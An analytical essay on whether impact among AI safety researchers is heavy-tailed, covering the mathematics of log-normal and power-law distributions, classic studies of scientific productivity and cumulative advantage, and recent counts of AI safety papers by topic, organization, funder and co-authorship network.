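# How unequal is impact across AI safety researchers and projects?

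## What the claim says and how inequality of impact is measured

Many of the people who hire, fund and train AI safety researchers believe that a few researchers account for most of the field's progress, as do a few papers and a few organizations. They call impact "heavy-tailed", or say that it "follows a power law". A hiring manager who believes this will search for months and leave a post empty rather than give it to someone merely good. A funder who believes it will worry less about the average grant than about missing the one that matters. If researchers differ only modestly, both are wasting time and would do better to take on more people sooner.

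AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Technical researchers look for ways to train models that do what their developers intend, try to understand what happens inside neural networks, and test models for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy, governance and advocacy. Rough estimates from September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 of them technical, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Company staff are the hardest to count. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, from March 2026, the data firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the figure was too low but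 declined to give a better one. The 2025 estimates had included only about a hundred people at these companies, so combining the two counts suggests a field of around 1,400, the top 1% of which is 14 people. This total leaves out an unknown number of academics who do safety work under another name.

The claim is usually stated loosely enough to mislead. For example, the 80,000 Hours article *How much do people differ in productivity?*, by the career-advice charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd, states that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations over their careers than the other 90%. If that compares totals, the top 10% hold 83% of all citations. If it compares averages per head, they hold about 36%. The figure in the underlying data is 34%, so the per-head reading is correct, but a reader who thought the comparison was of totals would believe the profession was far more unequal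 than it is.

### Output, recognition and impact

Impact here means the difference a researcher's work makes to AI risk. Nobody has measured this for any researcher. People instead measure output and recognition, which they hope correlate with impact. Output is the papers, software, test results and memos a researcher produces, and recognition is the citations and attention that this work receives.

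A hypothetical researcher finishes two papers in three years, while her typical colleague finishes four, so her output is low. One paper introduces a benchmark that other people find convenient. It is cited 900 times, which puts her near the top of the field for recognition, but no company changes how it trains or releases a model because of it. The other paper, which hardly anyone cites, describes a gap in a common method for monitoring AI systems, and an engineer at one company reads it and closes the gap. Whatever impact she has comes from that fix. She would rank near the bottom by papers and near the top by citations, but neither ranking would reflect the fix.

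The choice of measure can also determine how unequal impact appears. If reviewers score proposals from 1 to 10, the best proposal can score at most ten times as high as the worst, so the scores will look fairly equal even where the underlying value is not. Impact can also be negative, since some safety work may speed up the systems it was supposed to make safer, and shares of a total only make sense when nearly all contributions are positive. If three researchers contribute 10, 1 and −8, for example, the total is 3 and the top researcher's share is 333%.

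### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

Suppose somebody had a sound number for each researcher's impact. The mean is the total divided by the number of researchers, and the median is the value for the researcher in the middle. If five researchers produce 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 units, the median is 3 and the mean is 20. The top share is the fraction of the total that comes from a chosen top group, such as the top 1% or 10%. In this example, the top 20% is one person, who produces 90% of the total.

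Two families of distributions come up often in this subject. The first is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. It tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together. How unequal it is depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Someone one standard deviation above the median on the log scale produces 2.7 times as much as the median person if σ = 1, and 7.4 times as much if σ = 2.

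Two formulas do most of the work:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

share of the top fraction p = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the cut-off for the fraction in question, in standard deviations (2.33 for the top 1% and 1.28 for the top 10%). The second formula comes from weighting each person by their output, which turns shares of people into shares of output. For a log-normal, this weighting shifts the bell curve right by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. A cut-off that was z standard deviations above the centre is now z − σ above it, so the share of output beyond it is Φ(σ − z).

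| σ | Top 1% produces | Top 10% produces | Mean ÷ median | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 59% | 3.1 | 33 |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 7.4 | 105 |

The claim that "a few people produce most of the progress" can describe very different fields to hire in, depending on what fraction "a few" means. Under the formula, a top fraction produces exactly half of the total when σ equals its z, so the top 10% produce most of the progress only if σ exceeds 1.28. For the top 1%, σ must exceed 2.33, and at that value the mean impact is about fifteen times the median.

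The second family is the power law, in which the share of cases larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is greater than 1, the top fraction p produces p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. When α = 2, this is the square root of p, so the top 1% produces 10% of the total and the top 10% produces 32%. As α falls towards 1, the share produced by even a very small top fraction approaches 100%.

In ordinary data the two families look much alike, and they differ noticeably only in cases so rare that hardly anyone has seen one. In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), the fullest literature review of the evidence on performance, Daniel and Todd warn against taking the curves in published papers at face value. They cite work by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, who re-examined 24 data sets in which earlier researchers had claimed to find a power law. The three ruled out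 a power law in seven of the data sets, and in 16 of the other 17 another curve fitted about as well.

Small differences in the fit can also change the estimated top share a lot. For the time that authors spend on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, two standard software packages gave values of α that differed by 0.12. One value implies that the top 1% of authors hold 71% of the time on the list, and the other implies 46%. In a field whose top 1% is fourteen people, an argument over which curve is the true one won't be resolved, and it is better to estimate the top share.

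### Why "heavy-tailed" alone settles little

Daniel and Todd use "heavy-tailed" in a strict sense, for a distribution whose tail is heavier than that of an exponential distribution. A tail is heavy in this sense if the average amount by which people above a given level exceed it keeps growing as that level rises. Wealth has a heavy tail, so a newcomer who is the richest person in a room may own more than everyone else there combined. Height does not, and a newcomer who is the tallest will probably be taller than the next tallest by only a centimetre or two.

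By this definition every log-normal is heavy-tailed, however small its σ. The label therefore covers every row of the table above, from a field where the top 1% produces 3% to one where it produces 37%. The range in real data is wider still. These are some of the top shares in the review:

| What is counted | Among whom | Top 1% holds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity | Y Combinator start-ups | over 80% |
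| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list | authors with at least six weeks on it | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, divided among co-authors | scientists with roughly above-average totals | 26% |
| Income | the world, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations over a career | scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers over a career | scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | job applicants | 3.7% |
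| Output in jobs such as mail carrier | job applicants | 3.0% |

Scientists' paper output is modeled with a heavy-tailed distribution and cooks' output with a bell curve, yet the two are almost equally unequal in practice. Inequality differs by a factor of more than ten between scientists' citations and start-up equity, although both are heavy-tailed.

The two rows on scientific careers are the nearest thing in the list to AI safety research, and they give the strong form of the claim little help. Among scientists with long careers, it takes the top 20% to reach half of all citations. Nor do small steps up the ranking bring enormous gains. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who moves from the 80th percentile of a heavy-tailed field to the 90th or 95th could expect several times the output. For career citations, the 80th percentile stands at 2.1 times the median and the 90th at 3.1 times,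 a gain of about half. A fivefold gain between the 80th and the 95th would take a σ of about 2. (Citations are recognition, of course, and impact might well be more unequal. There is no data either way.)

Daniel and Todd describe their work as a shallow review and advise readers to check any particular number before relying on it. They say the review left them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are common in performance that can be predicted in advance. Many of the shares come from fitted curves rather than raw counts. The figures for cooks and mail carriers are based on a bell curve that the original researchers seem to have assumed without testing.

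That last point prompted the most useful exchange in the comments when the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, from finance, simulated several log-normal distributions and showed that some are less concentrated at the top than the right-hand half of a bell curve. With σ at about 0.3, the top 1% produces 2.2% of the total, compared with about 3.5% for the half bell curve. Todd had said that heavy tails can arise when two ordinary traits, such as intelligence and effort, multiply together. The commenter simulated this with two traits that vary about as much as IQ scores do, and the top 1% produced 1.6% of the total. He suspected that the output of cooks and mail carriers was also log-normal. If so, he thought, the review's summary was confused in contrasting "heavy-tailed" science with "thin-tailed" routine jobs, and he would have dropped the term "heavy-tailed"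 altogether.

Daniel granted that the summary could confuse people. He also thought it close to meaningless to ask which kind of curve job performance really follows, because any curve only approximates a messier process. The two sides hardly differed on what to do about the confusion. The review already advised readers to ask how heavy the tail is, by looking at the top 1%'s share of the total or comparing the top 1% with the median, rather than treat "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. The term is sensibly used as a matter of degree, with a distribution being more heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up more of its total.

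Other commenters objected to the word "performance". The review opens by noting that the top 1% of successful authors stay on the bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median author in the group. One reader replied that such authors are probably a little more talented, with slightly better marketing, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales, and that citations work the same way because everyone cites the paper that everyone else cites. Another asked whether a funder should pay a thousand times more for a scientist with a thousand times the citations, when the runner-up's work may be nearly as good. Daniel and Todd agreed that talent need not explain the gaps. Daniel replied that people who want to do good care about results, whatever mixture of skill and luck produced them. This seems right for judging the past, but a funder has to choose before the results are in,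 and can use only the part of the inequality that somebody could have predicted.

### Unequal among whom?

The claim that the best AI safety researchers are ten times as good as the rest could compare them with everyone who applies to a training fellowship (some admit fewer than 3% of applicants), everyone who works in the field, or the few dozen best-known researchers. The ratio can vary greatly depending on which group is used.

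Suppose that 10,000 people apply to work in a field, that their potential output is log-normally distributed with σ = 1, and that employers hire exactly the best 1,000. Among all the applicants, the top 1% would account for 9% of the total output, and a person at the edge of that top 1% would produce ten times as much as the median applicant. Among the 1,000 employees, the top 1% would account for under 5%, and a person at the edge of that group would produce about four times as much as the median employee. Among the 100 best, the figures would be 3.5% and about three times. So a hiring manager who reads a large pile of applications and a team leader who compares her colleagues can disagree about how unequal researchers are, and both be right. Real selection is much less accurate, which would leave more of the original inequality in place.

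Under a power law, by contrast, the top 1%'s share stays the same however high the bar for joining the group is set. If wealth follows a power law, the richest 1% of billionaires hold the same fraction of billionaires' wealth as the richest 1% of millionaires hold of millionaires'. In the data that Daniel and Todd gathered, inequality often seems to rise as the group becomes more select. The top 1% of long-career scientists write 4% of that group's papers. Among scientists with at least the equivalent of one sole-authored paper in *Nature*, the top 1% account for 14% of the credit for papers there. The comparison is rough because the journal and the way of counting change along with the group, and Daniel and Todd say they don't know how general the pattern is. They tentatively suggest that success brings further success, and that this has had more time to widen the gaps between people in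 a group that has already come through several rounds of selection.

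## How unequal scientific output is, and what makes it so

AI safety is too young and too small for anyone to have traced how its output is distributed among researchers over whole careers. In older sciences, people have counted scientists' papers since the 1920s and compared their citations since the 1960s. Together these counts give a fair idea of how much researchers differ in output and recognition, though neither measures impact. The causes of these differences are harder to establish, and the proposed explanations have very different implications for anyone who hires or funds researchers.

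### Papers and citations

Alfred Lotka made the first well-known count of papers per scientist in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). He counted the papers of 6,891 chemists listed under A and B in an index to *Chemical Abstracts*, and of 1,325 physicists in a German history of physics. In both groups, the number of people with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one. So for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and 1 has ten. About 60% of all authors have only one paper.

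Under this law, the share of papers written by the top authors depends on how many papers the most prolific author has. For every 100 authors with one paper, those with n papers write 100/n papers in total, and the sum 100 + 50 + 33 + 25 + … grows without limit as n increases. If nobody has more than 100 papers, authors with more than ten are about 5% of all authors and write 44% of the papers. If the record is 1,000 papers, they are about 6% and write 61%.

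Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a simpler rule in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963): if you take the square root of the number of authors in a field, that many people write half of the papers. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers. In a field of 10,000, 100 people would, or 1%, so a field would become more unequal just by growing.

Price's rule fits the data badly, though it is still popular. Paul Nicholls compared it with a large collection of author counts in 1988 and found little support for it. It also fails for the 401,445 mathematicians whose papers Clauset, Shalizi and Newman analysed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). By Price's rule, the top 634 (the square root of the total) should have written half of the papers. The mathematicians averaged 7.2 papers each, with a standard deviation of 16.5, so the top 634 can't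 have written more than about 9%. The paper's fitted curve for the most prolific authors puts the figure nearer 5%.

Given the same mean and standard deviation, the top 1% of mathematicians could have written at most 24% of the papers. The true figure could still be well above the 4% that Daniel and Todd give for the top 1% of scientists with long careers. The database includes everyone who has published at least one paper in mathematics, and a group with so many one-time authors will look more unequal than a group of career scientists.

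Citations also vary between fields for reasons unrelated to merit. Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano pointed out in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008) that a paper with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. When they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the curves for different fields nearly coincided. A log-normal with σ of about 1.14 fitted them, which implies that the top 1% of papers in a field receive about 12% of its citations and the top 10% receive 44%. Ludo Waltman and colleagues later repeated the analysis on more fields and found that many have similar distributions, but there are enough exceptions that "universality" is too strong. Comparing a technical AI safety paper with a policy paper by citations requires the same correction.

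These shares are for individual papers. A scientist's career total combines highly cited papers with rarely cited ones, which makes totals more equal than citations to single papers. This may be why the top 1% of scientists with long careers received only 7.2% of that group's citations.

### The dispute over the bell curve

Psychologists who study work long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged this assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Most were researchers, 490,185 of them across 54 fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted each researcher's articles in their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009, then fitted a bell curve and a Pareto distribution, a standard form of power law, to each field. The Pareto distribution fitted better in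 all 54. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve implies that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more articles, but 460 did.

The bell curve was always likely to fit poorly, though. The average author in agriculture had 1.9 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A bell curve with those values would give more than a third of the authors less than one article, but the data include only people who published at least one. The result is also much weaker evidence for the power law than against the bell curve. Lotka's inverse-square law would give about 1,600 of the authors ten or more articles, over three times the real number. O'Boyle and Aguinis didn't test any of the many curves that fall between the two.

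Other critics questioned the data. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013) argued in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality* that the extreme skew may come from the choice of measure. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of performance from it, including that it covers the full range of performers. A count of articles in five top journals fails this condition because it leaves out researchers who spent the decade trying and failing to publish in them. *Normal density is not fractal* (2012), a post on the blog OR in OB World, made a related point. Professional athletes presumably come from the right-hand tail of a bell curve of athletic ability, and that tail on its own looks much more like a Pareto curve than a bell curve. Strong skew among professionals is therefore compatible with ordinary variation in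 the population they come from. The same may be true of AI safety researchers, who have also been through several rounds of selection.

Comparing more distributions would have been fairer, but it might not have identified a best fit. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a parabola that bends downwards. When σ is large, the parabola is so wide that the short stretch covered by a data set's tail looks straight. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three sets looked roughly straight.

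They therefore replaced inspection with a series of tests. They first estimated the point above which a power law might hold. They then generated thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law and counted how often these strayed further from their own best-fitting curve than the real data did from theirs. If fewer than 10% did, they rejected the power law. Finally, they compared how probable the real data were under the power law and under each rival distribution.

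Two of their data sets concern science: the mathematicians' papers, and the citations to 415,229 papers published in 1981. A power law was plausible for both, but a log-normal did just as well. (The comparisons gave p-values of 0.93 and 0.89, and a value near zero would have favoured one of the curves.) The power law was also tested only on the extreme tail, the 0.25% of mathematicians with at least 133 papers and the 0.8% of papers with at least 160 citations, so the result doesn't justify using it to describe the other 99%.

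Even the exponent is uncertain. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimated α at 2.2, but earlier analyses of the same citation data had put it at 1.5 and 1.9. All three published the exponent of the density, which is higher by one. Taken at face value, α values of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2 imply that the top 1% of papers in the tail receive 22%, 11% and 8% of the tail's citations, respectively. 80,000 Hours (2021) leans towards the view that the log-normal usually fits better, but concedes that often nobody can tell.

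Aguinis later moved away from the pure power law. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared how well seven curves fit 229 samples, covering about 625,000 people in occupations from film directing to grocery checkout. In 75% of the samples, the curve that fit best had an exponential tail. It was either an exponential distribution or a power law with an exponential cut-off at the top. In *Team Performance*, Bradley and Aguinis (2022) applied the method to 200,825 teams. Only 11% of their 274 distributions were bell curves, and 73% of the rest were power laws with a cut-off.

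In an exponential distribution, the top 1% produce 5.6% of the total and the top 10% produce 33%. Such distributions are technically not heavy-tailed. The research programme began with claims that power laws were everywhere, but it has ended up with a much milder kind of inequality, which still produces far more stars than a bell curve would.

The newest evidence on scientists, *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026), covers grants to 524 biology professors funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,323 computer scientists funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It compares how well a log-normal, a power law and a geometric curve (the whole-number version of an exponential) fit roughly the top 80% of each group. The log-normal fit best in both groups, and the power law clearly failed. If the log-normal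 is right, the means and standard deviations suggest that the top 1% of grantees held about 7% of the awards in biology and 5% in computer science.

Testing a power law on the top 80% is harsh, since its defenders usually claim only that it fits the far tail. But the top 5% of the biologists is 26 people, too few for any test to settle whether a power law fits them.

The geometric curve fitted best for only one group of biologists, those who won their first awards between 1996 and 2000. Zhukov and colleagues connect this with the doubling of the NIH budget around that time. They reason that when money is plentiful, a past award matters less for winning the next one, so results look more like independent draws. I would like this to be true, because it suggests that funders can affect how unequal a field becomes.

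 The evidence is thin, however: the log-normal passed the test nearly as well in that group, and it is only one group.

Research money may be more unequal than the number of awards, because awards differ greatly in size. Brown (2026), in *The Potential for an Innovation Winter*, reports that research spending per faculty member at Boston University has a heavy tail that resembles a Pareto curve. Grants are partly a reward for past research and partly an input to future research, and explanations of inequality begin to differ on this point.

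### Abilities that multiply

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, reported that publication rates in large American laboratories followed a log-normal curve. He suggested that this is because a researcher's output is proportional to the product of eight abilities: thinking of a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal and persisting through the revisions. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of them would then produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If output were proportional to their sum instead, the same person would produce only 1.5 times as much.

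How common such people are depends on whether the abilities go together. Suppose each ability varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, so that someone one standard deviation above the median is 28% better at that step. If the eight abilities are independent, the chance of being at least 50% better than the median at all eight is about 1 in 17 billion. σ for output is then 0.25 × √8, or 0.71, and the top 1% produce about 5% of the total. If each person is equally good at all eight, σ is 0.25 × 8, or 2, and the top 1% produce 37%. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of abilities, the top 1% produce 14%. Shockley's factor of 26 illustrates how advantages multiply and is not based on measurements of anyone's eight abilities.

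In his model, help with any one step raises output in proportion. A researcher who writes badly would double her output if an editor made her twice as effective at writing, just as she would if she became twice as good at finding problems. A laboratory can therefore narrow the gaps in output between its members by helping them with the steps they are bad at.

Michael Kremer applied similar arithmetic to teams in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a job consists of several tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the fraction of the job's value that survives his or her task. Multiplying all the q's gives the fraction that the team delivers. With ten tasks, a team of workers at q = 0.99 delivers 90% of the possible value and a team at q = 0.90 delivers 35%, so a 10% difference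 in quality between workers produces a 2.6-fold difference in output between teams.

Good workers also add more value when their colleagues are good. Replacing one person at 0.90 with one at 0.99 adds 2.4 times as much value when the other nine are at 0.99 as when they are at 0.90. Strong teams can therefore outbid weak ones for strong recruits. Kremer predicts that talented people will cluster, and that organizations will differ in output and pay by much more than their staff differ in skill.

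Because q cannot exceed 1, the O-ring model can explain why many teams deliver little, but not how one researcher could be a hundred times as good as a competent colleague. It suits tests of an AI system's dangerous abilities, which a single bug can invalidate, but not the search for a new idea, where nine failed attempts don't reduce the value of a tenth that succeeds.

### Winning and the advantage of having won

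Sherwin Rosen showed in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that tiny differences in ability can produce huge differences in reward. He considered markets where customers do not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent performance, and where a performer can serve a much larger audience at little extra cost. In such a market, slightly better performers take most of the sales. In Rosen's model, the gap in earnings widens when technology enlarges the audience, even if nobody's talent has changed.

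Research has both features. Suppose two teams release tools for monitoring AI systems, and 1,000 engineers need one. The better tool is worth 105 units to each engineer and the other is worth 100. All the engineers choose the better tool, so if we judge by the number of users, it gets credit for the full 105,000 units and its rival gets none. But without the better tool, the engineers would have used the other one and lost only 5 units each. The winning team has therefore contributed 5,000 units, less than a twentieth of the amount credited to it.

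Cumulative advantage can produce unequal success even among people who are equally good, whereas in Rosen's account the winner is at least slightly better. Robert Merton described it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery independently, colleagues give the famous one most of the credit. That credit brings money, students and attention, which make the next success more likely. mathbabe's *If you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015) uses a similar argument to criticize research that treats output as performance. Its example is a basketball player who is a little better, gets more time on court and so scores more points.

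In Price's 1976 mathematical model of this process, a paper's chance of attracting the next citation rises in proportion to the citations it already has, with a small allowance so that new papers can get their first. A simplified version shows that luck alone can produce large gaps. Two identical papers start with one citation each, and each later citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to that paper's share of the citations so far. In the long run every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one paper ends up with at least nine times as many citations as the other.

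When there are many papers, the simplest form of Price's model produces a power law with α just above 1. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman analysed citation data and found an α of about 2.2, which means far less inequality. The difference is presumably because papers go out of date and readers notice when a famous one is not very good.

Ability and cumulative advantage would both lead early winners to keep winning, so career records alone cannot separate the two. Separating them requires an experiment or a natural experiment.

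Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the best-known experiment, the Music Lab, and published it in 2006. They let 14,341 visitors to a website play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts started at zero in all eight worlds. If quality alone decided success, the same songs would have been the most downloaded in every world.

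Downloads were more unequal where visitors could see the counts, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. One song ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Inequality and unpredictability rose further when the experimenters sorted the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over the page. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

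Salganik and Watts later showed new visitors false popularity counts that reversed the true ranking. Most songs' later popularity followed the false ranking, although the very best songs eventually recovered. The effect may well be weaker in science, because researchers choosing what to cite know more about their subject than teenagers choosing a song. But researchers also see citation counts, and often find papers through search engines that favour well-cited work.

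*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) is the best test on scientists themselves. It uses review scores from a large Dutch programme of grants to recent PhDs to compare applicants just above the funding threshold with those just below it. Reviewers had judged the two groups almost equally good. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000.

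Bol and his colleagues found no evidence that the winners owed this to better work done with the first grant. Winning itself seems to have helped them. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for later grants less often. The study shows that people whom reviewers rated almost equally can have very different careers, but it only compares applicants near the funding threshold. Those with far higher scores may have been much better researchers.

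### Which differences are real

Joo and colleagues believe that the shape of a distribution reveals its cause. They attribute power laws to sudden, unpredictable leaps in output, log-normals to feedback in which past output increases future gains, and exponential tails to some people steadily accumulating output faster than others. Zhukov and colleagues instead take a log-normal as a sign of fairly open competition in which skill has had time to accumulate.

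The log-normal distribution has two possible explanations, and neither can be safely assumed. The factors that multiply to produce it could be Shockley's eight abilities, or they could be ten years of lucky breaks that each raised a researcher's budget by some percentage. It is also unclear why the top 1% of long-career scientists have a larger share of citations than of papers. Their papers may be better than average, or they may just be better known.

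Each mechanism therefore has to be judged separately. Shockley's and Kremer's produce real differences in contribution. If the productive researcher or team stopped working, some papers would not be written and some tests would be done wrong. Under Kremer's model, however, much of the difference comes from the team, and a researcher who moves to a weaker group loses that part of her advantage.

Rosen's mechanism mostly produces differences in recognition. A work's actual contribution is how much better it is than the next-best work, multiplied by the number of people who benefit. That can still be very large if the next-best work is poor or does not exist, which is more likely in a small field than a crowded one.

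The effect of cumulative advantage depends on what accumulates. When a paper attracts citations because it already has many, only recognition changes, since an identical paper with fewer citations would have served readers equally well. Money, staff and computing power, however, make more research possible. A researcher who narrowly wins a Dutch grant may go on to do more than one who narrowly loses, and the extra work is a real contribution. But the loser would probably have done about as much with the same money, so a funder who credits the whole difference to the winner's talent will overestimate what is lost by backing someone else.

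## How concentrated AI safety research is among papers, authors and organizations

Only a handful of counts exist for AI safety itself, all recent, and the people who made them defined the field's boundaries differently. The counts cover papers, citations and co-authorship, so they measure output and recognition but not impact.

Nobody seems to have published the most useful number, the share of papers or citations that belongs to the top 1% or 10% of AI safety researchers. There is also no published Gini coefficient for the field, which would measure inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). *Whose fairness?* (2026) uses Gini coefficients to measure how unevenly countries and institutions publish research on AI bias. One figure for AI safety circulates, but it is based on an assumption. A commenter on *Estimating the current and future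 number of AI safety researchers* applied Price's rule to a field of 400 people and concluded that 20 of them could well be making half of the contributions. The rule fits other sciences badly, and the commenter gave no data to suggest that it fits AI safety better.

### Papers at the main conferences

The largest count of strictly safety-focused papers covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026. Its compilers used a language model to sort all 55,794 accepted papers into AI safety, reliability, ethics and general capabilities, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. There were 9 such papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 has not yet taken place.

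*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports a similar count at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 from 2020 to 2025, or 3.1%. The count at the three conferences gives 3.2% for the same years. These percentages are close, but both counts relied on language models and broadly similar definitions, so they may share some mistakes.

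Four topics account for 73% of the 2,328 papers. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, with 657 papers. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended, 298 about robustness to hostile inputs and 286 about red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave.

Only nine papers are about AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. These counts may be low partly because the classifier gave each paper only one topic, so some work on control or model organisms could have ended up under monitoring (53 papers) or scheming and deception (34).

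Publishing habits probably explain more. The compilers warn that a large part of AI safety research appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, none of which they counted. Some research is never published. By 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, no longer published its research by default. A leading researcher on AI control might therefore barely appear in a ranking by conference papers, while a moderately productive interpretability researcher would rank high.

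### Organizations and funders

The compilers then searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They confirmed a connection to at least one of these for about 600 papers. The organizations that led the most papers were MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors (48 papers); Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46); and Google DeepMind (42).

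The ranking changes if an organization gets credit for every paper with at least one author from there. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, because company researchers often mentor or co-author work that somebody else leads.

| Who gets the credit | Papers | Share of all 2,328 safety papers | Share of the 600 or so tracked papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind, as lead organizations | 136 | 6% | 23% |
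| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, by any affiliation | up to 232 | up to 10% | up to 39% |
| Open Philanthropy, as a funder | 120 | 5% | 20% |

(The second row is an upper limit because some papers may have authors from more than one of the companies.)

The ranking of lead organizations also depends on rules that differ by type of organization. A company leads a paper only if its own staff do, while a fellowship program counts as the host even if it is named only in the acknowledgments. The compilers admit that the classifier applied the rules too loosely to Mila, crediting it with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. If the same rule applied to every organization, Google DeepMind might well come first.

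Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated than research. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. An acknowledgment can be for a travel grant or three years' salary, so these counts don't show how much each funder paid. Companies also pay their own researchers without any acknowledgment. But if Open Philanthropy changed its mind about a research topic, it could affect far more papers than if any other philanthropic funder did.

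These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Suppose ten students each write one paper during the same fellowship, with the same mentor and money from the same foundation. The papers are spread evenly across ten first authors, but all of them trace back to one mentor, one program and one funder. How much credit the mentor deserves is a separate question, but a field can have many authors and still depend on a few people's decisions.

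### Authors and the people who connect them

The best figures on authors come from a study of how much AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers about other subjects. This left 6,442 papers, split about equally between safety and ethics, with 20,690 authors.

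Of these authors, 4,564 (22%) had more than one paper in the collection. The other 78% had exactly one, compared with about 60% under Lotka's law. One-time authors are more common here than among the chemists and physicists of a century ago, partly because the field is young and people who published their first safety paper in 2025 have had little time to write a second.

Connections between researchers can also be concentrated in a few people. A group of social science PhD students studied who connects whom by choosing 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand and mapping the co-authorships among their 1,815 authors, who came from 363 institutions. The students wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so they started with landmark papers, followed leads from social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four expert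 reading lists.

They ranked authors by betweenness centrality, which counts how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between other people pass through a given person. Suppose two groups of five people never write with each other, and an eleventh person writes one paper with each group. All 25 chains between the groups pass through her, so she has the highest betweenness in the network with only two papers. A member of one group who has written twenty other papers, all with the same four colleagues, has a betweenness of zero.

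Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them had moved between academia and industry in mid-career. Among institutions, elite universities were the best connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower, because their researchers collaborate less with outsiders. The students thought a few superstar academics and the people with several affiliations might have an outsized influence on collaboration in the field.

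Part of this can be explained by how many papers each person has in the collection. Anyone with only one paper there has a betweenness of zero, because all their co-authors are already linked to one another. The students' percentages can only both be true if at least five sixths of the authors are at or below the 75th percentile, so many must be tied, presumably at zero. A high score may therefore show little more than that the students picked at least two of a person's papers. People with several papers have also had more opportunities to change their affiliation.

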